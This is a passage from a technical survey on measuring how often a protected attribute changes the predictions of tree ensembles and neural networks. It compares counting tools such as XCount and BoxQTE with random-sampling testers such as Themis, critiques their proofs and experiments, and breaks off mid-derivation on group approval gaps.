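With ε and δ both at 0.1, the estimate is within 10% of the true value in at least 90% of runs.

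Researchers applied model counting to neural networks before they applied it to trees. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) used it on binarized networks, which are easy to translate into logic because their weights are all +1 or −1. They trained four such networks on the Adult census data and estimated how many possible inputs would get a different income prediction after a change from female to male, from white to black, or from married to divorced. On average, the prediction changed for 19% of inputs. The direction varied between networks. Changing female to male raised the predicted income for 9% of inputs and lowered it for 2% in one network, but raised it for 6% and lowered it for 10% in another.

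The guarantee allowed each of these estimates to be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and by more than that with a probability of up to 0.2. The actual errors seem to have been much smaller. Baluta and colleagues separately estimated the shares of inputs that kept their prediction, got a higher one or got a lower one, and the three shares add up to between 98% and 103% in every case. Tightening the guarantee by reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time for marital status on one network from 20 minutes to almost nine hours.

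### Decision diagrams

Naik and colleagues replace the general-purpose formula with a data structure that suits trees better. A binary decision diagram stores a logical formula as a flowchart in which each node tests one bit and each path ends at 0 or 1. Unlike in an ordinary decision tree, every path tests the bits in the same order, and identical parts of the chart are stored only once. An algebraic decision diagram works the same way, but its paths can end at any number, so it can store a raw score.

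Counting the solutions of a binary decision diagram takes one pass from the terminal nodes to the root. The share of assignments that lead from a node to 1 is the average of the shares for its two branches. Multiplying the root's share by the total number of assignments gives the number of solutions.

In the paper's two-tree example, two of the nine cells are sensitive at a score gap of 80. One tree outputs 30 for both cells. The other outputs 40 if the protected feature is below 3 and −45 if it is between 3 and 4, so the scores are 70 and −15.

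Naik and colleagues describe an exact method that finds such cells with a single diagram for the whole ensemble:

1. Convert each tree to an algebraic diagram and add the diagrams together, so that every bit string leads to its raw score.
2. Exclude the impossible bit strings.
3. Make a copy in which the protected attribute has its own new set of bits. The two diagrams now share the unprotected features but can have different values for the protected one.
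4. Subtract one diagram from the other.
5. Replace each end value with 1 if it exceeds the score gap and with 0 if it doesn't, and exclude pairs that are more than d thresholds apart.
6. Count the solutions.

As printed, the last step counts pairs, not cells, because each solution still includes the copied bits. It also counts each pair in only one direction, because the subtraction gives 85 in one direction and −85 in the other. It would give 1 instead of 2 for the two-tree example, and 6 pairs instead of 10 cells for the loan model with race free to change and a score gap of 0.9. The result can also be too high. If race had six intervals, three with high scores and three with low ones, there would be nine pairs among six cells. A correct version would use the absolute difference, then eliminate the copied bits, keeping a cell if at least one setting of those bits gives it a partner.

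The bigger problem is memory. The loan model's trees have only nine leaves, but its 12 boxes all have different scores, so the diagram for the sum needs 12 end nodes. If nearly every box in a large ensemble has a different score, the diagram has few identical parts to merge and grows almost as fast as the number of boxes.

Single diagrams can work for other purposes. Gossen and Steffen (2019), in *Large Random Forests*, merged each random forest into one diagram to make predictions faster. They acknowledge that the diagrams could grow exponentially, but in their experiments the final diagrams were smaller than the forests. Their trees vote for classes, so many paths lead to the same vote totals, and the finished diagram needs to record only the winning class. They also removed paths whose comparisons contradict each other. A count based on score gaps can remove such paths too, but it needs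 the scores rather than just the winning class, and different paths rarely lead to the same score because the leaves are real-valued.

### Dividing the count into subproblems

XCount avoids the large diagram by fixing the protected attribute before it adds anything up. It proceeds as follows:

1. List the intervals of the protected attribute. For race in the loan model, these are codes 0–1, code 2 and codes 3–4.
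2. Form every ordered pair of intervals that are at most d thresholds apart. Each pair is a subproblem. With d = 2, the loan model has six.
3. For each subproblem, prune every tree twice, once for each interval. The results of all comparisons on race are now known, so the pruned trees test only income and age.
4. Convert the pruned trees to diagrams, subtract one version of each tree from the other, and add up the differences.
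5. Keep the combinations of income and age for which the total exceeds the score gap.

For the subproblem that compares codes 3–4 with codes 0–1, the differences are:

| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 300 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 300 to below 600 | −0.87 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 600 or more | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |

With a score gap of 0.9, only incomes below 300 remain. Age makes no difference, so there are two solutions, one for each age group. The subproblem that compares codes 3–4 with code 2 has a total of 0.92 for all incomes below 600, which gives four solutions. The other four subproblems have no solutions.

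Subtracting tree by tree keeps the diagrams small. Tree 3 never tests race, so it cancels out and doesn't multiply the number of end values. Every branch that leads to the same leaf for both intervals also cancels out. If XCount added up the trees first, it would store the distinctions made by these trees and branches and remove them only at the end.

Each solution stands for two cells, one for each race interval. The six solutions therefore give 12 cells, but two cells are counted twice, so the correct count is 10. These are the low-income cells for codes 3–4, which belong to both subproblems because they have partners among codes 0–1 and also in code 2.

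This overlap can't occur if the protected attribute has a single threshold, as a two-valued sex feature does. There are then only two subproblems, one for combinations where men score higher by more than the gap and one for combinations where women do, and no combination can be in both. An auditor can get the exact cell count by doubling the total number of solutions. Sampling is necessary only for attributes with more than two intervals.

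More thresholds also mean more subproblems. An attribute with m thresholds has 2m subproblems if its value may cross only one threshold at a time, but m(m + 1) if it may change freely. An age feature with 30 thresholds has 60 subproblems in the first case and 930 in the second. If several attributes are protected, their numbers of intervals are multiplied together.

### Estimating the size of the union

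In a realistic model, the subproblems may have billions of solutions, so listing the cells to remove duplicates isn't practical. XCount uses a technique from Pepin, a tool that Soos, Sarkar and colleagues built for a certain class of logical formulas (*Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter*, 2024). Pepin is based on a method by Meel and colleagues for sets that arrive one after another. That method must count the members of each set, draw a random member and check whether a given item belongs to the set, all of which are easy with decision diagrams.

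XCount stores a limited sample of cells and a sampling rate p, which starts at 1. For each subproblem, it does the following:

1. Remove from the sample every cell that belongs to the new set.
2. Draw a random whole number N from a Poisson distribution with mean t · p, where t is the number of cells in the new set.
3. If the sample would reach its size limit with N more cells, halve p, discard each stored cell with a probability of one half, and reduce N in the same random way. Repeat this until the new cells fit.
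4. Draw N random cells from the new set, allowing repeats, and add them to the sample.

The final estimate is the sample size divided by the sampling rate p. If XCount ends with 5,000 cells and p = 1/1,024, the estimate is 5.12 million sensitive cells.

The removal in step 1 prevents double counting, because a cell can enter the final sample only through the last set that contains it. In the loan model, suppose XCount processes the set with four cells first. It adds four cells on average, and on average two of them also belong to the set with eight. XCount removes those before it samples the larger set, so the final sample has 2 + 8 = 10 cells on average.

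The printed algorithm, however, sets t to the number of solutions instead of the number of cells. For each solution it draws, it picks one of the two intervals at random. Every cell would then enter the sample at half the intended rate, and the estimate for the loan model would be 5 on average. To correct this, t has to be twice the number of solutions. The mistake is probably only in the printed algorithm, because each solution corresponds to two cells in the paper's worked example, the proof uses the number of cells, and an error of a factor of two would have been obvious when Naik and colleagues compared XCount's results with exact counts.

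### The guarantee and its proof

If C is the true cell count and Ĉ the estimate, the theorem states that

Pr[ (1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C ] ≥ 1 − δ

The sample limit depends on ε, δ and the number of subproblems n:

limit = max( 12 ln(24/δ)/ε², 6(ln(6/δ) + ln n) )

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the first expression is 1,200 × ln 240, or about 6,577, and the second is far smaller for any realistic n. The limit is the same whether the model has ten thousand sensitive cells or a trillion. Halving the permitted error ε to 0.05 raises the limit to 26,307, while reducing the failure probability δ to 0.01 raises it only to 9,340.

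One possible failure is that the sample is unrepresentative even though the rate is high enough. At rate p, the sample size has a Poisson distribution with mean λ = C · p, and the probability that it differs from λ by more than ελ is at most 2 exp(−ε²λ/3). In the proof, a rate is high enough if λ is at least a quarter of the limit. At the lowest such rate, this probability is at most δ/12.

But XCount could stop at any of several rates, so the proof has to add up the chances for all of them. The printed proof multiplies the largest chance by the number of rates and bounds the product by δ/6, which is correct for two rates but not for more. A model with a million sensitive cells has ten possible rates, for which the product is 10δ/12.

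The original proof by Soos and colleagues avoids this problem. Doubling the rate doubles λ, which squares the exponential term. With q = δ/24, the chances are at most 2q, 2q², 2q⁴ and so on. Their sum is less than 4q = δ/6, however many rates there are. For δ = 0.1, the first term is 0.0083 and the next is 0.00003. The theorem therefore holds despite this error in the printed proof.

XCount could also halve the rate too often. This happens only if the sample reaches the limit at a rate where its expected size is less than half the limit. The probability of that is at most δ/(6n) for each subproblem, or δ/6 in total. The probability of either error is therefore at most δ/3, which is within the permitted δ.

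Both versions of the proof assume that C is at least a quarter of the limit, or about 1,644 cells, so neither covers smaller counts. With fewer cells, the rate normally stays at 1, but the algorithm still draws a random number of them. If a model has ten sensitive cells, the sample size is between 9 and 11 in only 36% of runs, while the guarantee requires 90%. For the two-tree example, the estimate would be zero in 14% of runs. At these settings, the guarantee fails below roughly 270 cells.

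The method of Meel and colleagues used a binomial distribution, which at a rate of 1 always gives the full size of the set. Soos and colleagues replaced it because drawing binomial numbers for sets with around 2¹⁰⁰ members was too slow. Storing every distinct cell as long as the rate is 1 would be a simple remedy, and the actual program may already do this. An auditor still shouldn't take an estimate of zero as proof that there are no sensitive cells. The solution counts of the subproblems are exact, and the cell count is certainly zero only if all of them are zero.

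### Speed and accuracy

Naik and colleagues trained XGBoost models on ten datasets, with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. In each model, they picked eight features at random and treated each in turn as the protected attribute. A few small models used fewer than eight features, so the total was 3,194 instances. Every run had a limit of 1,800 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The protected feature could cross one threshold, and both ε and δ were 0.1.

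XCount was compared with the single diagram and with two general-purpose counters, Ganak and ApproxMC, which received the problem as a logical formula. ApproxMC uses random constraints to split the solutions into small groups of similar size, counts one group and multiplies by the number of groups. Ganak supplied the exact counts, but it is also probabilistic. According to *CCDD* (2022), a paper on a rival counter, it returns the exact count with a chosen confidence, 95% by default.

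| Method | Instances solved | Share | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% | 179 s |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% | 505 s |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% | 320 s |
| Single diagram | 153 | 5% | 19 s |

(The average times follow from the paper's overall scores, which count each unfinished run as 3,600 seconds. They cover different instances for each method. The single diagram looks fast because it solved only the easiest ones.)

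XCount solved more than twice as many instances as Ganak but still failed on just over half. The number of thresholds predicts failure well, and above 400 thresholds XCount solved less than half of the instances. The largest models had 712 thresholds for the Adult data and 1,176 for Diabetes, so XCount may well fail within these limits on a model with 100 trees, a common size in practice. The server had 629 GB of memory, and an auditor checking a single model could allow much more than 4 GB.

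On the instances that Ganak also solved, 99% of XCount's counts were within 10% of the exact number. This is better than the guarantee requires, as expected, because a sample of 3,300 to 6,600 cells typically has an error of 1% to 2%. An error above 10% should almost never occur for a large count, so the exceptions were probably instances with few sensitive cells.

Naik and colleagues also removed parts of XCount to see how much each contributes, using 509 instances from the Adult data. The complete version solved 345, the version that merged the subproblems exactly instead of sampling solved 289, and the version that added up the trees before subtracting solved 197. Early subtraction therefore helps more than sampling does, and with exact merging, the same approach can give an exact count for many models of moderate size. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) presents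 a newer estimator and compares it with Pepin, but a better estimator would improve only the merging step.

These experiments measure speed and provide little evidence about fairness. Only the Adult and Diabetes datasets, with 636 of the instances, are about people. The others include data on wine quality, particle physics and images of handwritten digits. The protected features were chosen at random, so even in the Adult instances they include features such as working hours.

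Limiting the change to one threshold also made the task easier than many audits would be, because only neighbouring intervals are compared. Naik and colleagues don't report how much slower XCount becomes if the attribute can change freely. A smaller score gap also slows it down. On the Adult models, they tried gaps from 0.02 to 20 and found that XCount performed worse at the lower ones, where more cells qualify.

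Rounding adds an uncertainty that ε doesn't cover. All the methods used leaf values rounded to three decimal places, which can change the difference between two scores by up to 0.1 in a model with 100 trees. That hardly matters for a score gap of 2, but the gap for the Higgs and Supersymmetry data was only 0.05. Most rounding errors cancel out, so the typical effect is much smaller, but the guarantee applies only to the rounded model.

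### A test with regularization

To show a use for the count, Naik and colleagues studied regularization, which discourages a model from becoming too complex during training. They used an L1 penalty, which adds α times the sum of the absolute leaf values to the quantity that training minimizes. They expected a model trained with a higher penalty to have fewer sensitive cells, because it would fit less of the noise in the data.

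They trained models on Adult with 20, 30 or 40 trees of depth 3 or 4, and treated each of 13 features in turn as protected, which gave 78 configurations. For each configuration, they used penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 10. They set the score gap to 0.5 and divided each model's count by the count for the corresponding model without a penalty. They excluded cases where the unpenalised model had no sensitive cells or where the protected feature was missing from the models.

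The relative count tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy hardly changed. For 40 trees of depth 3, accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 85.9%. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of how well the models perform here. Going by the paper's precision and recall figures, only about 16% of the people in the data belong to the positive class, which the model is meant to detect, so a model that always predicted the other class would be right about 84% of the time. But the models also ranked people equally well at all four penalties, with a probability of 0.867 that a random member of the positive class scores higher than a random member of the negative class.

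The study shows that some training choices change the cell count but barely affect standard performance measures. It doesn't show that the penalised models are fairer, because an L1 penalty reduces the leaf values as well as the number of splits, and smaller leaf values automatically mean smaller score gaps. Suppose a developer multiplies every leaf value in the loan model by 0.9. No decision changes, so race can still decide the outcome for 30.3% of inputs. But the largest score differences between race codes fall from 1.07 and 0.92 to 0.96 and 0.83, and the number of cells with a gap above 0.9 drops from 10 to 4.

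Counting changed decisions at each penalty would remove this effect. Reporting race, sex and age separately would also help. Naik and colleagues combine the results for all 13 features, most of which, such as capital gains and hours worked, are not protected attributes.

### XCount and BoxQTE compared

There is no direct comparison of the two counters. Zhao and colleagues published first, and Naik and colleagues don't mention BoxQTE. They write that they know of no earlier work on quantitative sensitivity or fairness in tree ensembles. The tools also answer different questions:

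| | BoxQTE | XCount |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | inputs, by volume | cells, each counted once |
| Required change | decision | raw score, by more than the gap |
| Unprotected features | may differ within a tolerance | must stay in the same interval |
| Protected attribute | any permitted value | at most d thresholds away |
| Guarantee | certain upper and lower bounds | error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ |
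| If stopped early | bounds remain valid | no guarantee for the full count |
| Models tested | 50 trees of depth 3 | 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 |

The XCount experiments used larger models than the BoxQTE experiments, but this doesn't prove that XCount is faster. The two sets of experiments used different computers and time limits, and Adult is the only dataset they have in common. BoxQTE also finished in all its settings, including those with a tolerance, which XCount doesn't support.

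BoxQTE's bounds limit the absolute error, so an auditor who has to decide whether a model exceeds a fixed percentage can stop as soon as both bounds are on the same side of it. XCount limits the relative error, which is more useful for comparing two models that both have few sensitive cells, provided the counts aren't so small that its guarantee fails. For example, if one model has 0.01% sensitive cells and another has 0.04%, estimates within 10% are precise enough to rank them, while bounds a percentage point apart are not.

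An auditor can't make XCount count changed decisions simply by replacing the score gap, because XCount's most effective speed-up depends on that gap. The speed-up subtracts one score from the other tree by tree, which preserves their difference but not the scores themselves. In the loan model, changing race from code 2 to code 3 raises the score by 0.92 for everyone with an income below 600. Whether this turns a refusal into an approval depends on age, but age drops out of the difference when tree 3 cancels. A version of XCount for decisions would have to keep both total scores, including the trees that never test the protected attribute.

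## Which inputs matter, and when random sampling is enough

BoxQTE and XCount give every combination of features the same weight, whether it is common among loan applicants or never occurs. A model can therefore get a bad result because of inputs it will never receive, or a good result even though race decides the outcome for many of its applicants.

### Impossible and unlikely inputs

With the Adult census features, many possible inputs are inconsistent. Each record gives education twice, as a category and as a number from 1 to 16. If an auditor draws every feature uniformly and independently, the two match in one input in 16. The "relationship" feature has six values, including "Husband" and "Wife", so one input in six is a female husband or a male wife, both of which are very rare in these 1994 data. Only about 5% of inputs have matching education values and include neither of these pairings.

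Other inputs are possible but rare. In the Adult dataset, capital gains range from 0 to 99,999. More than nine in ten people have none, but a uniform draw from that range is above 10,000 about nine times out of ten.

A solver that looks for any sensitive pair can easily return such inputs. Varshney and colleagues show a pair that their tool SViM found on an Adult model, with sex as the protected attribute and no preference for realistic inputs. The person is 86, has never married and works 99 hours a week without pay. The record lists both a large capital gain and a large capital loss, and it gives the person's education as high school but the education number as 16, which stands for a doctorate. A developer could reasonably ignore that the model's prediction for this person depends on sex.

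The measured share of decisions that depend on the protected attribute also differs between random inputs and real people. For the largest Adult model of Calzavara and colleagues, the upper limit was 23.5% for random inputs and 0.6% for real people.

### Keeping the search close to the data

SViM has two ways of favouring realistic pairs. The first scores each input by how common its feature values are. For each feature i, it calculates πᵢ(v), the share of training records that fall in the same interval between thresholds as the value v. The score of an input is the product

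π(x) = π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂) · … · πₙ(xₙ)

and the solver looks for the sensitive pair with the largest π(x) · π(x′). Since a mixed-integer solver can only maximise sums, SViM uses the logarithms of the shares. This objective replaces SViM's usual one.

The second way excludes regions that contain no training data. An SMT solver searches for such a region, defined by a range of one feature or a combination of ranges of several. The ends of each range must be thresholds of the model, and the search favors wide ranges. SViM then adds a rule that neither input of the pair may lie in that region, and searches for another. In the experiments, Varshney and colleagues allowed up to 1,500 such rules, each with at most three conditions.

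They tested both methods on their binary models, measuring the distance from the box that contains the pair to the nearest data record:

| Search | Mean distance to the data | Closer than the plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | – |
| Empty regions excluded | 0.31 | 80.5% of cases |
| Common values preferred | 0.26 | 76.6% of cases |
| Both | 0.17 | about 86% of cases |

The distance leaves out the protected attribute, so an input can be close to a real record even when its protected value conflicts with its other values. With both methods, SViM found a new pair for sex on the Adult model. The pair describes a married, 46-year-old self-employed craft worker from France who works 50 hours a week. Its distance to the nearest record is 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the 86-year-old. But the relationship value is "Husband" in both inputs, and one of them is female. The pair also combines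 a doctorate with the education number 13, which stands for a bachelor's degree.

The scoring method can't prevent this because it treats the features as independent. "Husband" and "female" are both common values, so the product of their frequencies is high even though the two hardly ever occur together. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well with strongly dependent features. A rule against female husbands would have excluded the pair, but SViM adds such a rule only if the model's thresholds isolate that combination and no training record has it.

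Such a rule could also hide discrimination. If female husbands are not permitted, no husband can be paired with an otherwise identical input of the other sex, so the search can't find any sensitive pair among married men. The model could use sex to decide every one of their cases and still pass. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) warn of this risk in *Fairness Testing* when inputs are restricted to real-world ones.

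An auditor could apply the restriction to only one input of each pair, so that every sensitive input is realistic, although its partner might not be. This is better, but the training data contains few or no female husbands, so the model's prediction for one reflects what it learned from other people. A more meaningful comparison would change "Husband" to "Wife" along with the sex. The auditor can do this by treating both features as protected and adding a rule that they must match.

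Excluding regions with no training records can also leave out people whom a fairness audit should cover. A region may be empty because nobody fits its description or because the people who do belong to a small group, and the data alone aren't enough to tell which.

SViM returns only one pair, so these methods improve that example but don't measure how many realistic inputs are sensitive. The rules could also be useful for counting because they use the model's own thresholds. For example, BoxQTE could exclude the empty regions from both the count of sensitive inputs and the total.

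### Weighting the count by a distribution

An auditor can weight each input by how likely it is instead of dividing inputs into realistic and unrealistic ones. If P is a probability distribution over the inputs, the weighted sensitive share is the probability that an input drawn from P is sensitive. The uniform share is the special case in which all inputs are equally likely.

In the loan model, the sensitive inputs are those with age at least 50 and income below 600, which make up 30.3% of the input space. Suppose 25% of a lender's applicants are at least 50 and 80% have incomes below 600. If age and income are independent, 20% of applicants are sensitive. Otherwise, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on how many of the older applicants have low incomes. The separate distributions of age and income are therefore not enough to determine the share of sensitive applicants.

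BoxQTE could compute a weighted share with a small change, replacing every volume with a probability, and its bounds would stay valid. If the features are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges, which is as easy to calculate as its volume. In a realistic distribution, features depend on each other, so BoxQTE would need a separate estimate of each box's probability.

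Choosing the distribution is harder. Galhotra and colleagues call a score computed on part of the input space, or on an expected pattern of use, "apparent" discrimination. They give no confidence level for it because they consider it only as reliable as the developers' belief that the chosen inputs are representative. A lender's applicants can change after a marketing campaign or a move into a new region, which may make last year's weighted share out of date. The uniform share doesn't depend on such changes, and it gives full weight to unusual people, who would barely affect a weighted count. An auditor with the data could report both shares.

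### Checking only real records

The simplest realistic distribution gives equal weight to each record in a dataset and no weight to any other input. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021) used this approach in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, several years before the first counters for tree ensembles. They measured the share of people in the test data for whom the model gives the same decision on every similar input, including inputs that are not in the data.

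If only the protected attribute may change, the check needs no special method. The auditor runs the model once for each value of the attribute and compares the decisions. It becomes harder if numerical features may differ as well, because there are then too many similar inputs to try. Ranzato and colleagues use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that follows a whole set of inputs through a program at once. Their verifier, Silva, works roughly as follows:

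1. Describe everyone similar to the person by a range for each feature.
2. Find the leaves that inputs in these ranges can reach in the first tree.
3. Continue from each of those leaves into the next tree, keeping only combinations of leaves that some input in the ranges can reach.
4. Stop if two inputs with different decisions turn up. If every combination gives the same decision, the person is certified.

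Silva's answer is exact for trees that compare one numerical feature at a time. If each category has its own yes-or-no feature, Silva also needs the rule that exactly one of those features is on. A person stays uncertified if the time limit runs out, so time-outs can only lower the measured share of certified people.

Ranzato and colleagues applied this to random forests and to trees from their own training method, FATT, which is designed to raise the certified share. FATT starts with 32 trees and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of different trees, makes random changes and favours the trees with the best scores. The conference version of the paper, *Fairness-Aware Training of Decision Trees by Abstract Interpretation*, gives the score as 0.9 times the accuracy plus 0.1 times the certified share, both measured on the training data.

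The table shows the share of test records certified when only the protected attribute may change, and the share certified when some numerical features may also differ slightly (age by up to about four years in Adult). The protected attribute is sex for Adult and German, race for COMPAS, state for Crime, and sex and age group for Health.

| Dataset | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, FATT | Protected attribute only, forest | Protected attribute only, FATT | With numerical differences, forest | With numerical differences, FATT |
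|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 100% | 77.5% | 95.2% |
| COMPAS | 66.6% | 64.1% | 48.0% | 100% | 30.9% | 86.0% |
| Crime | 81.0% | 79.5% | 86.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 75.2% |
| German | 76.5% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 100% | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| Health | 85.3% | 77.9% | 7.8% | 99.99% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
| Average | 78.4% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 100% | 46.7% | 90.6% |

Changing the recorded race can change a forest's prediction for more than half of the people in the COMPAS test data. In the Health data, changing sex or age group can change it for 92%.

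FATT's improvement is less impressive than it looks. A forest trained without the protected attribute would also reach 100% when only that attribute may change. When numerical differences are allowed, part of the gain comes from very simple models. A model that gives everyone the same decision is perfectly fair by this measure, and on the German data it would be right 71% of the time. FATT's German model, which has two leaves and so makes a single comparison, is right 72% of the time.

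Ranzato and colleagues also trained ordinary decision trees with the same limits on depth and leaf size as the FATT trees. With numerical differences, these trees had an average certified share of 70.0%, compared with 52.3% for ordinary trees without the limits and 90.6% for FATT trees. Using simpler trees therefore accounts for nearly half of FATT's advantage over ordinary trees. The limits reduced the ordinary trees' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

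The conference version lists quantitative verification with probabilistic guarantees as future work. BoxQTE and XCount have since made it possible to count over the whole input space. Training methods seem to have progressed more slowly. FATT produces single trees, and in 2026 Varshney and colleagues still listed training less sensitive ensembles as future work.

### Estimating the sensitive share from random inputs

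An auditor can check whether the protected attribute alone can change the decision on a real record by running the model a few times. The same check works on random inputs, so an auditor can estimate the sensitive share without analysing the trees. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis to do this for any decision software. Their causal discrimination score is the same quantity as the sensitive share, and they defined it six years before the paper on DeepGemini appeared.

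The user gives Themis the program, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable error. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw an input uniformly at random and run the program on it.
2. Try the other values of the protected attributes until one changes the decision or none are left.
3. Update p, the share of inputs so far whose decision changed.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, stop if the margin of error is below the acceptable error.

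The margin of error for r inputs is

z · √( p(1 − p) / r )

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With the loan model's share of 30.3%, Themis would need about 8,100 inputs to get the margin below one percentage point.

This formula is an approximation that fails for rare cases. If no decision has changed yet, p and the margin are both 0, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum number of inputs. If the minimum is 1,000 and the true share is 0.04%, Themis would find no cases in two runs out of three and report a share of zero with a margin of zero. When n inputs include no cases, it is more accurate to report an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% here.

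Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true share is. To be within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, an auditor needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 inputs. The formula doesn't contain the number of trees, their depth or the number of features. A model with 1,000 trees needs no more samples than the loan model, although each run takes longer.

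An absolute error of one percentage point is of little use if the share itself is far below 1%. The auditor may then want to see at least one case, or to know the share to within a tenth of its value. For a true share p, the chance of seeing at least one case in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a relative error of ε, a standard Chernoff bound gives a sufficient sample of 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p). The first three shares in this table are ones that BoxQTE measured:

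| True share | Inputs for a 95% chance of one case | Inputs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 8.17% (Bank, age) | 36 | 13,500 |
| 0.36% (Adult, age) | 831 | 307,000 |
| 0.04% (Credit, age) | 7,500 | 2.8 million |
| one in a million | 3 million | 1.1 billion |

The Chernoff bound is cautious. The usual normal approximation gives about 960,000 inputs instead of 2.8 million for a share of 0.04%.

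Even 2.8 million inputs are manageable for the models in the BoxQTE experiments. Each model has 50 trees of depth 3, so running it on one input takes at most 150 comparisons. If age can take 74 values, testing every input at every age takes up to 31 billion comparisons. An efficient program might do this in about half a minute on one processor core, close to the 27 seconds BoxQTE took to compute the exact share for Credit with age protected.

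Sampling also requires only the model's decisions, so a lender doesn't have to disclose the trees to the auditor. Weighting is simple too, because the auditor can draw inputs from any distribution, or from a list of real applicants, instead of uniformly.

### BoxQTE against four testing tools

Zhao and colleagues compared BoxQTE with Themis and three newer tools for finding sensitive inputs: SG, ExpGA and AFT. They used ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, without a tolerance or a confidence threshold. Each testing tool ran for an hour. BoxQTE first computed the exact share of sensitive inputs, then drew up to a million examples from the sensitive boxes.

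| Tool | Sensitive inputs found, average | Time, average |
|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 503,976 | 50.4 s |
| AFT | 41,219 | 3,600 s |
| ExpGA | 7,989 | 3,600 s |
| Themis | 771 | 3,600 s |
| SG | 294 | 3,600 s |

The average number of examples BoxQTE found depends mainly on the limit of one million. It reached or almost reached the limit in five settings, found 31,658 and 8,118 examples in the two COMPAS settings, and proved that the other three have none. With a limit of ten million, the average could have been nearly ten times as high. Once BoxQTE has found the boxes, generating more examples takes almost no extra computation, but they add little information.

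The comparison is also uneven because BoxQTE uses the trees' structure, while the other tools use only the model's decisions. Zhao and colleagues explain that they knew of no testing tool that uses the structure of tree ensembles.

The tests didn't include a simple program that draws random inputs in large batches. Themis was too slow to fill this role. On Bank, where 8.17% of inputs are sensitive, it found 2,257 of them in an hour. If it drew its inputs uniformly, it tested about 28,000, or eight per second. In the other settings, the same calculation gives between 7 and 32 per second. Themis is probably slow because it runs the model on one input at a time.

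A random sampler that tested about 7,300 inputs per second would have matched or beaten the best of the four testing tools in every setting. The most demanding case is Adult with age protected, where AFT found 94,328 sensitive inputs and a random sampler would need 26 million draws to find as many. With 74 possible ages, testing 7,300 inputs per second requires about 80 million comparisons per second, which one processor core can easily manage. The experiment therefore lacked an important baseline, plain sampling, and doesn't show that finding many sensitive inputs in these models requires formal methods.

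BoxQTE would still find examples much faster in the rarest cases. For Credit with age protected, it produced 999,987 examples in 31.7 seconds, while the best testing tool found 1,930 in an hour. A random sampler would need 2.5 billion draws to find a million examples.

### What an exact count adds

Random sampling cannot prove that a model has no sensitive inputs. If none of 2.8 million random inputs is sensitive, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of sensitive inputs is below about one in a million. In a model with ten features of 100 values each, that could still leave 100 trillion sensitive inputs. But an auditor who only needs to prove that there are none can use a verifier such as SViM instead of a counter.

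Counting has a clearer advantage over random sampling when there is a tolerance. Without one, the auditor can settle each random input by trying every value of the protected attribute. With a tolerance, a sensitive input may have very few partners among a huge number of similar inputs. Suppose five features may each differ by up to 5 in whole steps, and the decision changes only if each of the five takes one particular value. Only one in about 160,000 combinations is a partner. An auditor who tries a few hundred would usually miss it and count the input as fair, so the estimated share of sensitive inputs would be too low.

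An auditor could combine the two approaches by drawing random inputs and using a verifier like Silva to check all the inputs similar to each one. In the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, checking a record against a random forest took an average of about 3 milliseconds or less for four of the five datasets, even though the largest forest had 2.6 million leaves. At 3 milliseconds each, checking 18,400 inputs would take about a minute and give the share to within one percentage point. The fifth dataset, Crime, averaged two seconds per record, so the same number of checks would take about ten hours. A larger tolerance for what counts as similar could also slow the checks. Still, this combination might be practical for models with too many boxes for BoxQTE.

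When the share p of sensitive inputs is very small, the number of inputs that uniform sampling needs grows in proportion to 1/p, while the size of XCount's sample barely depends on how rare the sensitive cells are. If one input in a billion is sensitive, the Chernoff bound requires about 1.1 trillion random inputs for a relative error of 10%. Such a small share can still matter, because inputs that fill little of the input space can be common among people. In Adult, most people have neither capital gains nor capital losses, and they occupy only a few billionths of the input space. If the auditor has realistic data, sampling from those data is the easier way to find problems that affect such people.

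BoxQTE also shows where the sensitive inputs are, because it builds the total from boxes with exact limits. Random sampling gives only examples, so the auditor has to guess the limits from them. This is easy for the loan model, where about 5,600 of 18,400 random inputs would be sensitive. All of these would have ages of 50 or more and incomes below 600, and the highest income would probably be within a unit of the true limit. But in a model with 20 features and thousands of sensitive boxes, a few thousand examples may miss some boxes entirely.

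## How the count relates to differences between groups

The two inputs in a sensitive pair differ only in the protected attribute, unless the auditor allows a tolerance. The people in a group audit usually differ in other ways too, because members of one group may be older or earn less than members of another. The gap in approval rates is the sum of a part due to the protected attribute itself, which a count of sensitive inputs can bound, and a part due to these other differences, which the count doesn't measure.

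### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose the protected attribute has two values, 1 and 2, and x stands for all the other features. Let f(x, a) be 1 if the model approves an applicant with features x and attribute a, and 0 if it refuses. Let E₁ and E₂ be averages over the members of groups 1 and 2. The approval rates are r₁ = E₁[f(x, 1)] and r₂ = E₂[f(x, 2)].

The derivation needs one more quantity, E₁[f(x, 2)]. This is the approval rate that group 1 would have if the model received attribute 2 for all its members. Subtracting it from the gap and adding it back gives

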